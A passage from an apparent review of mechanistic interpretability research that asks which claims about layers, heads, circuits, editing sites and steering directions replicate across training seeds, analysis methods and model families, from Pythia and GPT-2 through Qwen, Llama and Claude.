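In the few cases where researchers can compare them, a claim about a band of layers holds up better after retraining and rewording than a claim about a single layer. Neither holds up well when the analysis method changes. In the largest test so far, defensible analyses of one behaviour in one model placed it in the late layers almost as often as in the early ones, although much of that disagreement comes from circuits so large that they can hardly be called early or late.

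### The same job in a neighbouring layer

The word "lamb" refers to an animal in "friendly lamb" and to meat in "marinated lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott studied how Pythia models tell such senses apart. They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the same word in two sentences, and checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. They also looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

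In nine versions of Pythia-14M trained with different seeds, performance rose sharply at similar points in training, and the largest changes in attention always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The location of the head that attended most strongly to the disambiguating word was less consistent. It was in layer 3 in roughly half the versions and in layer 4 in the rest. If the split was four to five, the head would be in the same layer in 16 of the 36 possible pairs of versions (44%), compared with an expected 17% if it were equally likely to develop in any of the six layers. A claim that the head is in layer 3 would therefore be more accurate than chance but wrong for about half the versions.

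Whether a coarser claim holds better depends on where its boundaries fall. Layers 3 and 4 are the middle third of this model, so "the middle third" is right for every version. Halves are coarser than thirds, but the midpoint separates layer 3 from layer 4, so "the first half" fails as often as "layer 3" does.

These heads may simply attend to the previous token rather than disambiguate. In the test sentences, the disambiguating word comes immediately before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott inserted words such as "sort of" between them, one of the two main heads in the standard Pythia-14M attended mostly to the inserted words. Their search may therefore have found some of the previous-token heads that Trott located in the same two layers.

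The band also changes with model size. The "middle third" claim replicates across seeds of the small model, but in the larger Pythia-410M, the six heads that attended most consistently to disambiguating words were all in the first six of 24 layers.

### Heads and layers under new prompt pairings

In activation patching, the researcher inserts values taken from a second prompt. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested how much the results depend on how the prompts are paired. One experiment used the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B on a task of tracking objects as they change places. Mazaheri patched 42 components, from single heads to the whole residual stream at one layer, under four random pairings of the prompts. After a standard correction for multiple tests, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components had significant effects under the respective pairings. Only 14 were significant under all four.

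A study with only one pairing would have reported between one and nine components that did not replicate. Ten of the 12 unstable components were individual heads in layer 39. The results for whole attention modules and the residual stream were stable.

The reason may be the size of the effects rather than the size of the units. The unstable heads shifted the readout by only 0.001 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A head with a much larger effect, about a fifth of the whole stream's, was significant under every pairing. Weak effects near a significance threshold will be significant in some tests and not in others, whatever the unit, just as edges near a cut-off are included in a circuit in some runs and not in others. More prompts would probably make some of the weak heads stable. A practical advantage of testing whole layers is that their effects are usually larger.

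Identifying the most important layer was harder. In another task, each prompt contained a passage and a table assigning a symbol to each of several languages, and the model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri patched the residual stream near the end of the prompt with values from a passage in a different language. If the patch transferred the language, the model should give that language's symbol from the original table. This effect was absent up to layer 33, appeared at layer 36 and levelled off between layers 39 and 45. Which of layers 39, 42 and 45 had the largest effect depended on the pairing, so Mazaheri claims a range of layers without naming the most important one.

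The importance of individual layers also depended on the task. On the language task, the attention module in layer 39 moved about 25 times as much information as the one in layer 48, but on the tracking task the two moved similar amounts.

The window seems to recur in a second model. Patching deeper layers of Qwen damaged its performance too much for the results to be informative, which left layers 36 to 42, or 56% to 66% of the way through the model. In gemma-4-31B-it, which has 62 layers, only layer 37 had an interpretable effect, and it is 60% of the way through. A randomly placed layer would fall in a window of this width about one time in ten, so the match is encouraging but far from conclusive. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, performed the task too poorly to test whether the window recurs.

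Changing the measure shifted where the effect appeared more than changing the model did. Mazaheri converted the residual stream at each layer into a ranking of possible words, then compared the rank of the passage's language in prompts that required it with its rank in prompts that didn't. The difference peaked at layer 26 when measured as a percentile and at layer 41 when measured as the logarithm of the rank. Qwen has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, so first and twenty-fifth place have almost the same percentile, and the percentile measure levels off where the effect is strongest. Both peaks are in the middle third of the model, but a narrower claim would have changed with the measure.

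### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

A line of work on factual knowledge shows that two reasonable ways of choosing a layer can be almost unrelated. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researcher adds random noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

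$$\text{Tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the right answer. Meng and colleagues used the average results to choose a layer for ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP.

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at that location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

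Those percentages exaggerate how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from edits failing at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation on average (58.5%), but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

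They conclude that tracing estimates which layers carry a fact during a computation, whereas editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Tracing may therefore identify the correct layer, but a successful edit at that layer does not confirm it.

Later work has found that tracing can also give different layers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced rephrased facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Tracing gave layers 12, 16 and 20 for three sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and layers 14 and 18 for two about the Space Needle. They report that the results tended to converge on a similar region, though this rests on a few examples chosen to demonstrate a software tool. All five layers are close together, but they fall on both sides of the boundary between the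 early and middle thirds of the model, near layer 16, so the name of the band would change with the wording.

Different localisation methods can agree at this coarser scale. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, a gradient method and removing MLPs pointed to the same region in both models, with tracing and removal each covering ten layers at a time. Editing success correlated closely with the tracing results across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but not in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a much broader range. The high correlation in LLaDA is compatible with the earlier result for GPT-J because it compares averages for different layers, whereas the GPT-J correlations compare different facts at the same layer.

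In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) searched for the best editing layer directly by editing every query at each layer of three models. A single fixed layer usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each query. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer succeeded on 99.9% of one dataset, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen separately for each query. The gap was widest in Gemma3-12B on biographies from Wikipedia, where the rates were 85% and 93%. The best layers were similar across five datasets, but their position in the network varied between models.

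Some of this agreement between datasets arises because many layers work. In LLaMA2-7B, three randomly chosen layers averaged 95.8% on one dataset, compared with 96.3% for the layer that Datta and colleagues selected, so the choice of layer hardly matters there. It matters more in Gemma3-12B, where the random layers averaged 82% and the selected layer reached 95%. Causal tracing also chose reasonable layers on average, and in GPT-2 XL the new method improved the overall score by only about 2% over tracing. The claims that replicate across datasets are about a good place to intervene in a particular model, which need not be where the model stores its facts.

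### Do models process text in stages?

The broadest claims about depth divide the whole model into stages. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Position | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens is highest; removing the first layer is catastrophic |
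| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Work out the meaning in context | Simple classifiers can read more and more from the activations, but the prediction barely improves |
| Prediction ensembling | After the midpoint | Turn meaning into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove what the prediction does not need | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

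Researchers tested how much individual layers matter by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two neighbouring layers. Models kept most of their predictions when these changes were made outside the first and last layers, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Models with more layers were more robust.

This tolerance may explain why single-layer claims are fragile. If two neighbouring layers can be swapped with little damage, it may not matter much which one performs a function, and training could place it in either. The tolerance would also make it less puzzling that edits at so many depths can change the same fact. Hase and colleagues found this surprising because they had assumed that reordering layers does great damage. The swaps suggest that order matters less among neighbouring middle layers, though swapping neighbours is a much milder change than moving a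 layer to the other end of the model.

The general order of the stages was similar in all three families. The last two stages also have some evidence from retraining. Gurnee and colleagues had already found the same progression from promoting to suppressing neurons in five separately trained versions of GPT-2 medium. But Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and say that stages can overlap. They also based the scheme on the same measurements they use to support it, so a new model could differ a lot and still fit. The first and last layers would stand out under almost any theory, because they are next to the model's input and output.

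The model families differed in some details. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic for Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions intact. Attention's contribution relative to that of the MLPs fell with depth, except in GPT-2, where it rose again in the final layer. The stages also describe averages over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues warn that a particular kind of token may not follow them.

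The window in Qwen looks like such an exception. It starts just after the midpoint, where MLPs should take over from attention according to the scheme. But Mazaheri found that attention brought in the language information there, and that no MLP tested within the window made a positive contribution. So a claim about what a band does on average is a poor guide to what it does on a specific task.

### Steering works best in the middle layers

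The choice of layer also affects steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a sparse autoencoder feature. Anthropic demonstrated steering on Claude 3 Sonnet using features from the middle of the model, where it expected to find abstract concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which has public autoencoders for all 32 layers.

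They reproduced the basic effect. Given "My favorite drink is", the model normally wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened a coffee feature from layer 18. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little influence in late ones. The best strength also varied between features and layers.

Ronge and colleagues call this a qualitative observation and did not measure success at each layer. The same setting may also be a stronger intervention in one layer than in another, so a fair ranking would require adjusting the strength for each layer. The result supports using the middle layers in Llama as well, but it does not identify a best layer or the limits of the band.

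Two features with nearly the same label can behave differently at different depths. The coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee and related words in English, German and Japanese. A feature in layer 29 with the automatic label "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This one example fits the idea that late layers deal more with specific tokens than with meanings. A claim about "the coffee feature" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the layer.

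### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale provides the most direct test of whether band claims survive a change of method. The study takes GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varies seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the quantity that the discovery algorithm tries to preserve
- the kind of ablation
- the way of altering the prompts
- the metric for judging the circuit
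- the cut-off for choosing its size
- the prompt variant
- the sampling seed

Every option comes from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run, so the choice of options or tests is unlikely to have produced the result.

The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One of the seven discovery options crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these (52%), no circuit met the cut-off, so 7,561 combinations produced a claim. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a claim about which band of layers dominates it. More detailed versions of the claim also included the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed) and the part of the prompt that matters most.

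The table shows the flip rate, which is how often two analyses gave different claims. The ceiling is the highest flip rate possible for that number of claims. The ceilings and percentages are calculated from Mahale's figures.

| Content of the claim | Different claims | Flip rate | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 86% |
| Band and size class | 9 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 82% |
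| Band, size class and part of the prompt | 12 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 84% |

Claims that name only the layer band flip less often than the detailed claims, but their ceiling, the highest flip rate possible, is lower almost in proportion. Relative to that ceiling, the coarser claims held no better. A separate set of claims, which put the part of the prompt first, also did not hold steadily better as they became coarser. Their flip rates were 79%, 88% and 77% of their ceilings, from the coarsest to the most detailed.

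However, the three levels in the table locate the behaviour equally precisely. The more detailed claims add other information about the circuit, but none names a layer or a head. The study therefore shows that claims about bands are unstable, but not whether claims about single layers are more or less stable. The same rule could assign each of the 3,218 distinct circuits to its dominant layer, so this could be tested with the existing data.

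### Early or late?

The analyses attributed the behaviour to early layers in 47.9% of cases, to late layers in 43.6% and to middle layers in 8.5%. Mahale describes the two leading answers as contradictory. But they come mostly from circuits of different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same claim within each size, and the published counts imply that this claim was "early layers, distributed". Subtracting them gives the following breakdown:

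| Circuits | Number | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,561 | 47.9% | 8.5% | 43.6% |
| Up to 2,000 edges | 4,869 | 19.1% | 13.2% | 67.8% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 edges | 2,692 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The largest circuits supply about three quarters of all the "early" answers. They are a poor basis for a claim about location because even random circuits of this size always lead to a single claim. This suggests that the answer comes from the rule and is weak evidence of how GPT-2 does the task.

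Among the smaller circuits, about two thirds of analyses agree that the late layers dominate. This is consistent with the name movers that Wang and colleagues found in layers 9 and 10. Their circuit also has heads in early layers that detect the repeated name. If each analysis must name one dominant band, two analyses could find both groups of heads and still give different answers. A claim such as "late heads copy the name" might be more stable than "the late layers dominate".

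Without the largest circuits, the flip rate for the band falls from 0.57 to 0.49, or 73% of its ceiling. The rate for the band and size class together is 0.75, or 85% of its ceiling. In this subset, a claim about the band alone therefore holds better than one that also includes the size class, but the band still flips almost half the time.

The fairest way to remove the influence of circuit size is to hold it fixed. When Mahale did this, the band flipped in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size, so discovered circuits do contain information about location. But the 27% averages over two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more never disagreed with others of their size. For circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the published figures imply that about 45% of same-size pairs disagreed, though this figure also counts differences in size class.

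Most of those pairs involve circuits of only ten edges, which barely do the task. But larger circuits disagreed too: 51% of the time for pairs of 1,000-edge circuits and 57% for pairs of 2,000-edge circuits.

### The analyst's choices and the study's limits

The choice of metric influenced the claim most. When Mahale compared only analyses with the same metric, the flip rate for the band and size class fell from 0.73 to 0.59. Fixing any other single choice lowered it by about 0.03 or less, and fixing the sampling seed lowered it by less than 0.001. New prompts could still change the claim, because the other six choices varied in this comparison and could hide the seed's effect. Isolating that effect would require changing only the prompts.

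Some metrics also contributed far more claims than others. The cut-off rejected 78% of analyses that used sufficiency, which usually measures how well a circuit works on its own, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which usually measures the damage from removing the circuit. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the claims, compared with an even share of 25%. This imbalance may help explain why there are so many tiny circuits. A different cut-off could change the flip rate in either direction.

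Mahale tried other definitions of the size classes and found flip rates between 0.70 and 0.77 for the band and size class together. The paper reports no similar check on the boundaries between bands, so some flips may be between neighbouring layers that fall in different bands.

The study also has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M with almost the same design, but with three sampling seeds instead of five. No result appears to have come out by early December 2026. The replication would show whether the instability extends to a second model, but not how retraining affects the band. Researchers could test that by repeating the analyses on several of Pythia-160M's public training runs and comparing how often the band changes with the method and with the training seed.

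## Which claims hold across whole models?

A claim about a whole model can describe an algorithm, a course of development or a shared geometry without specifying any head or layer. Within the Pythia family, such claims hold well across training, model sizes and seeds. Results across families are mixed. Researchers have transferred some tools between models with almost no loss, but other findings did not replicate in a new model.

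### Heads change while the algorithm stays

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, they used EAP-IG at each saved checkpoint to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

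The heads kept changing roles long after the models had learned the tasks. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, meaning the main head that raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took over. Heads keep their index within a training run, so these are real changes of role. A claim about head 4.6 can therefore fail in the same model after more training.

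To see whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects. The steps resemble those in GPT-2 small, with induction heads detecting the repeated name and copy-suppression heads lowering its score. For each step, the researchers then used path patching to compute

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of all heads that feed the same step}}$$

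Once the circuit had formed, the share contributed by heads in the description stayed roughly level in every model tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. If a model had switched to another method, heads outside the description would have contributed more and this share would have fallen.

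### How much "the same algorithm" allows

The test reassigns roles at every checkpoint, so it tolerates any number of swaps between heads. Its thresholds are also lenient. A head can count as a name mover with a copy score just above 10%, meaning that when it attends to a name, that name is among its five highest-scoring output tokens about one time in ten. To count as detecting the repetition, a head needs only an above-average score for induction or for attending to duplicates, plus a visual check of its attention.

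Tigges and colleagues concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but they applied the same ones throughout, so the stability of the shares is better evidence than their size. Computing the shares for random groups of the same number of heads would show how high a share has to be to count as evidence. A share of 50% also means that heads outside the description produce half the effect. The calculation compares heads only with other heads, so an MLP could take over part of a step without lowering the share.

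Some differences between the models could count as a change of algorithm. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. The larger Pythia models use duplicate-token heads to detect the repeated name, but Pythia-160M does not. All of these models fit the description "find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other". A description that included how the model finds the repeated name would separate Pythia-160M from the rest.

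The algorithm test also covers only one task and one training run at each model size. Those runs started from different weights, so their agreement is some evidence that a retrained model would learn the same algorithm, but they all used the same training data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### What ten training runs share

Claims about how models develop during training have a firmer basis, because van der Wal and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. In nearly all runs, the model began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. Most scores rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then levelled off. The curves for different model sizes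 had an average correlation of 0.99, but this is partly because the curves have a simple shape, as with previous-token heads.

The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the original run of the same size. Cohen's kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They suspect the early peak occurs because all the models start with the same wrong default answer. By the end of training, two runs can have nearly the same accuracy while getting different questions right. An explanation of why a model gave a particular answer may therefore not apply to a retrained copy, because the copy may answer differently.

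Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia-410M, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Pythia-410M, the largest model, has ten runs, so picking one at random gives a one in five chance of studying an outlier.

Van der Wal and colleagues also summarised each run as a path through five states, which a statistical model inferred from properties of the weights such as their size and variance. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers returned to earlier states, and left the usual path long before their accuracy fell. The number of checkpoints spent in each state predicted final accuracy almost perfectly for the 410M runs ($R^2 = 0.99$) but not for the 160M runs ($R^2 = 0.03$). With only ten runs, the same regression would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on random numbers, and the two outliers account for much of the variation at 410M.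 The method is therefore good at recognising a failed run, but there is little evidence that it can tell ordinary runs apart.

### Carrying a tool from one model to another

If two models share a geometry, a direction found in one should work in the other after translation. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran the same prompts through a source model and a target model and fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other. They built a tool in the source, passed it through the map and used it in the target, without labelled examples from the target.

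One tool was a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to the residual stream makes a model refuse harmless requests. Another was a correctness direction, built from the difference between activations on right and wrong answers, which the researchers used to choose among multiple-choice options. They compared each carried tool with the target's own:

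$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the refusal rate or the accuracy, and $E_0$ is its value without the tool. A recovery $R$ of 100% means the carried tool works as well as the native one, and a negative $R$ means it does worse than no tool. ARC contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions.

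| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough. Recovery averaged 102%, and 97% of 500 runs reached at least 80%, though the weakest reached 44%. Question answering needed more added examples. On ARC, adding the answer options of 10 questions from each dataset gave 43% recovery, and using 200 questions from each gave 88%.

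The extra prompts help because a linear map cannot carry a direction along which its training prompts never varied. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score $c$, from 0 to 1, for how much of a tool lies in directions that the prompts cover. If the two models correspond linearly, the angle $\theta$ between the carried tool and the native one satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

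where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the tool. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet coverage for the ARC tool was only 0.58, because the tool reads a question followed by an answer and the map had seen questions alone. Two models can therefore correspond well on one kind of text while a map fitted there fails on another.

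The 102% for refusal is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the map could learn from the added prompts how the target separates harmful from harmless requests, even if the models had little else in common. Building the direction in the target from the same 32 prompts works nearly as well (97%). Using ordinary questions is a stricter test, and it gave 54%. The correctness result is also more informative, because the source must have supplied useful information about which direction to use. Without labels, the main direction of variation in the target's own activations gave a recovery of −14% on ARC, compared with 88% for the carried tool.

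### 110 pairs, but only 11 models

The 11 models form 110 ordered pairs, and each model belongs to 20 of them, so one unusual model can affect many results. Armstrong and colleagues computed 95% intervals in two ways, by resampling the pairs as if they were independent and by resampling the models.

| Tool and map | Recovery | Resampling pairs | Resampling models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, ordinary questions | 54% | 47 to 59% | 37 to 70% |
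| ARC, ordinary questions | 16% | 2 to 30% | −23 to 46% |
| ARC, with added prompts | 88% | 81 to 93% | 66 to 101% |
| TruthfulQA, ordinary questions | 77% | 73 to 80% | 69 to 85% |

Resampling models generally gives intervals two to three times wider than resampling pairs. For ARC with ordinary questions, this changes the conclusion. The intervals from resampling pairs suggest that some of the tool's effect transfers, but those from resampling models are also consistent with no transfer. The same problem arises with retrained models, because ten training runs form 45 pairs but there are only ten independent runs.

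### Do models converge on one representation?

Successful transfer between model families fits the broader Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as text and images, converge on a shared model of reality. Their evidence was that an input's nearest neighbours match more closely across more capable models. Later studies disputed how much this shows. One argued that only local neighbourhoods converge, and another that only coarse structure does.

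Shi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some criteria being stricter than others. Suppose one model places three inputs at distances of 1, 4 and 5 from one another, and another places them at 1, 1.2 and 1.3, with the pairs in the same order. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the order of the distances is the same, but the distances differ. Models with the same distances must have the same nearest neighbours, but the reverse isn't true, so a claim that two models share a representation needs to include the criterion.

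Shi and colleagues also analyse what separate training runs share. In a linear autoencoder, multiplying the representation $h$ by an invertible matrix $V$ leaves the output unchanged if the output weights $W$ become $WV^{-1}$. They prove that, under an idealised form of gradient descent, the starting weights influence which of these equivalent versions a run reaches. More data does not make the distances within the representation agree across runs, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does. With or without weight decay, a linear classifier can read out the same information from two runs on the same data. A claim about what the representation contains would therefore replicate in both cases, but a claim about its distances might not replicate without weight decay.

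The training objective can matter too. In a second theoretical model, Shi and colleagues consider two learners with different contrastive objectives, which train a model to place related inputs close together. With enough data, the squared distances $D$ in one learner become

$$g_t(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

in the other, where $t$ is a fixed setting. This function always increases, so the learners agree on neighbours and on the order of distances, but it compresses large distances more than small ones. Both proofs depend on simplified models, and experiments on networks outside their assumptions contradicted several of the predictions. They explain how a weaker claim about geometry can replicate when a stronger one fails, but they do not establish which claims hold for language models.

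### Introspection in Claude and Llama

In 2026, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the direction for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The strictest criterion required a model to stay coherent, and to notice the injection and name the concept before it could infer the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met this criterion in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

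An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, and found no successes in 400 trials. When the injection was weak, the text was coherent but the concept did not appear. When it was strong, Llama named the concept but wrote nonsense.

Lindsey tested Claude models and left open whether the ability was general or specific to Anthropic's training, so the original claim did not cover Llama. The failure on Llama counts against the ability being general, but the researcher tried only two concepts, on a compressed copy of the model, with 20 trials per setting. Twenty trials would produce no successes about 1% of the time if Llama's true success rate at that setting were 20%, and about 36% of the time if it were 5%. A weaker claim may carry over, since Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models could detect an anomaly without identifying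 the concept.

### The J-lens on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns a model's activations at an intermediate layer into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer $\ell$, they average the effect of a small change in the residual stream on its final value, over many prompts and token positions:

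$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

They then multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into scores for words. An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$ and treats the activation as if it came from the last layer. They argue that the J-lens finds meaningful information in earlier layers, where the logit lens does not.

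A hobbyist tested this on GPT-2. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next-token prediction in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting the next few tokens. When the hobbyist kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the J-lens did better than the logit lens in seven layers, but this was not a meaningful improvement, because its top predictions for 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas.

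The original claim is worded to cover language models in general, including GPT-2, but its main examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. The test also judged the lens on token prediction, whereas *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the words that the lens reveals as concepts the model is reasoning with, as distinct from predictions of the next token. The hobbyist fitted the lens on at most 150 text sequences, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original. The result is therefore evidence against using the J-lens to predict tokens in GPT-2, but only weak evidence against the main claim.

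Some of the findings hold outside Claude. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated them on an open-weight model. He was one of the commentators Anthropic invited to respond to the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues).

### Steering methods that work in some models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on many more models than the original studies had used. One of them, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually. The original DoLa paper reported results only for Llama 1, one of the ten models in the new test. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised Llama 1's accuracy from 26% to 32% and Pythia's from 23% to 26%. Accuracy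 did not change in five of the other eight models and fell in three. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so an earlier layer offered little useful contrast.

The other two methods try to replace the examples in a prompt with a single vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer on such a prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on up to 36 models and 11 tasks. The table shows how often a vector reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

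| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These figures are on the high side because they use the best result from many settings. The original studies had tested only a handful of models, which left out most of the 36. Function vectors also rest partly on the assumption that a small number of heads carry the information about a task, and this failed to generalise. When Mistral 7B had to name capital cities, the vector did not work until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the model's total, and it kept improving up to 512.

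The high recovery rates for carried tools are compatible with these failures, because Armstrong and colleagues counted only targets in which the native tool worked. They excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with, and they excluded the two smallest models from the ARC results. Their evidence supports the claim that a linear map can usually carry a direction from one model to another if the direction works in both. Researchers still have to check that it works in each model, and at what depth. In Qwen2.5-72B, the refusal direction had no effect halfway through the network, where it worked in the other targets, but it was fully effective three quarters of the way through.

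## Should papers state the level at which a claim is expected to hold?

Researchers should state the level at which they expect a claim to hold. The same experiment can support a claim about one head in one model or about a kind of head in many models, and readers often can't tell which claim the researchers are making. Stating the level takes a few sentences. Several recent proposals for better reporting would help, but most address the strength of the evidence and don't cover the size of the unit a claim is about.

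### One model or models in general

Trott borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. "Head 9.9 copies the remaining name" is a sensible idiographic claim about the GPT-2 small that OpenAI released. It fails as a claim about GPT-2 models in general because head numbers don't correspond between separately trained copies. Trott thinks mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly aim for general claims but study single models and rarely say which larger population those models represent.

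Trott writes a model as $m_{A,\theta,D}$, where $A$ is the architecture, $\theta$ the starting weights and $D$ the training data. The same notation can specify which models a claim covers. A claim about the released GPT-2 small fixes all three. A claim about retrained copies lets $\theta$ vary, and a claim about language models in general lets all three vary.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the choice of what to vary implies something about the claim. Researchers who compare models across seeds implicitly treat the details of any one seed as noise. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to make such choices deliberately and openly, and they cite a precedent from language research. Under the "Bender Rule", authors should name the languages they study, because so many had studied English and drawn conclusions about language in general.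 A paper that examines GPT-2 small and concludes that "language models" have name mover heads overgeneralizes in a similar way.

Biderman and colleagues also argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description if the neurons involved keep changing, because a scientific theory should describe what stays the same, not implementation details. Their example is hypothetical, and the studies they cite for it mainly concern attention heads that change roles or layers. Direct evidence on neurons mostly supports them, although 1% to 5% of GPT-2's neurons recur across seeds. They also acknowledge that high-level mechanisms can vary widely between models. Researchers therefore need to test which level is right instead of assuming that a coarser description will be more stable.

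### Five things that could carry over

Authors can use Trott's five axes of correspondence to state what they expect to find in another model. The right-hand column shows each axis applied to the name movers.

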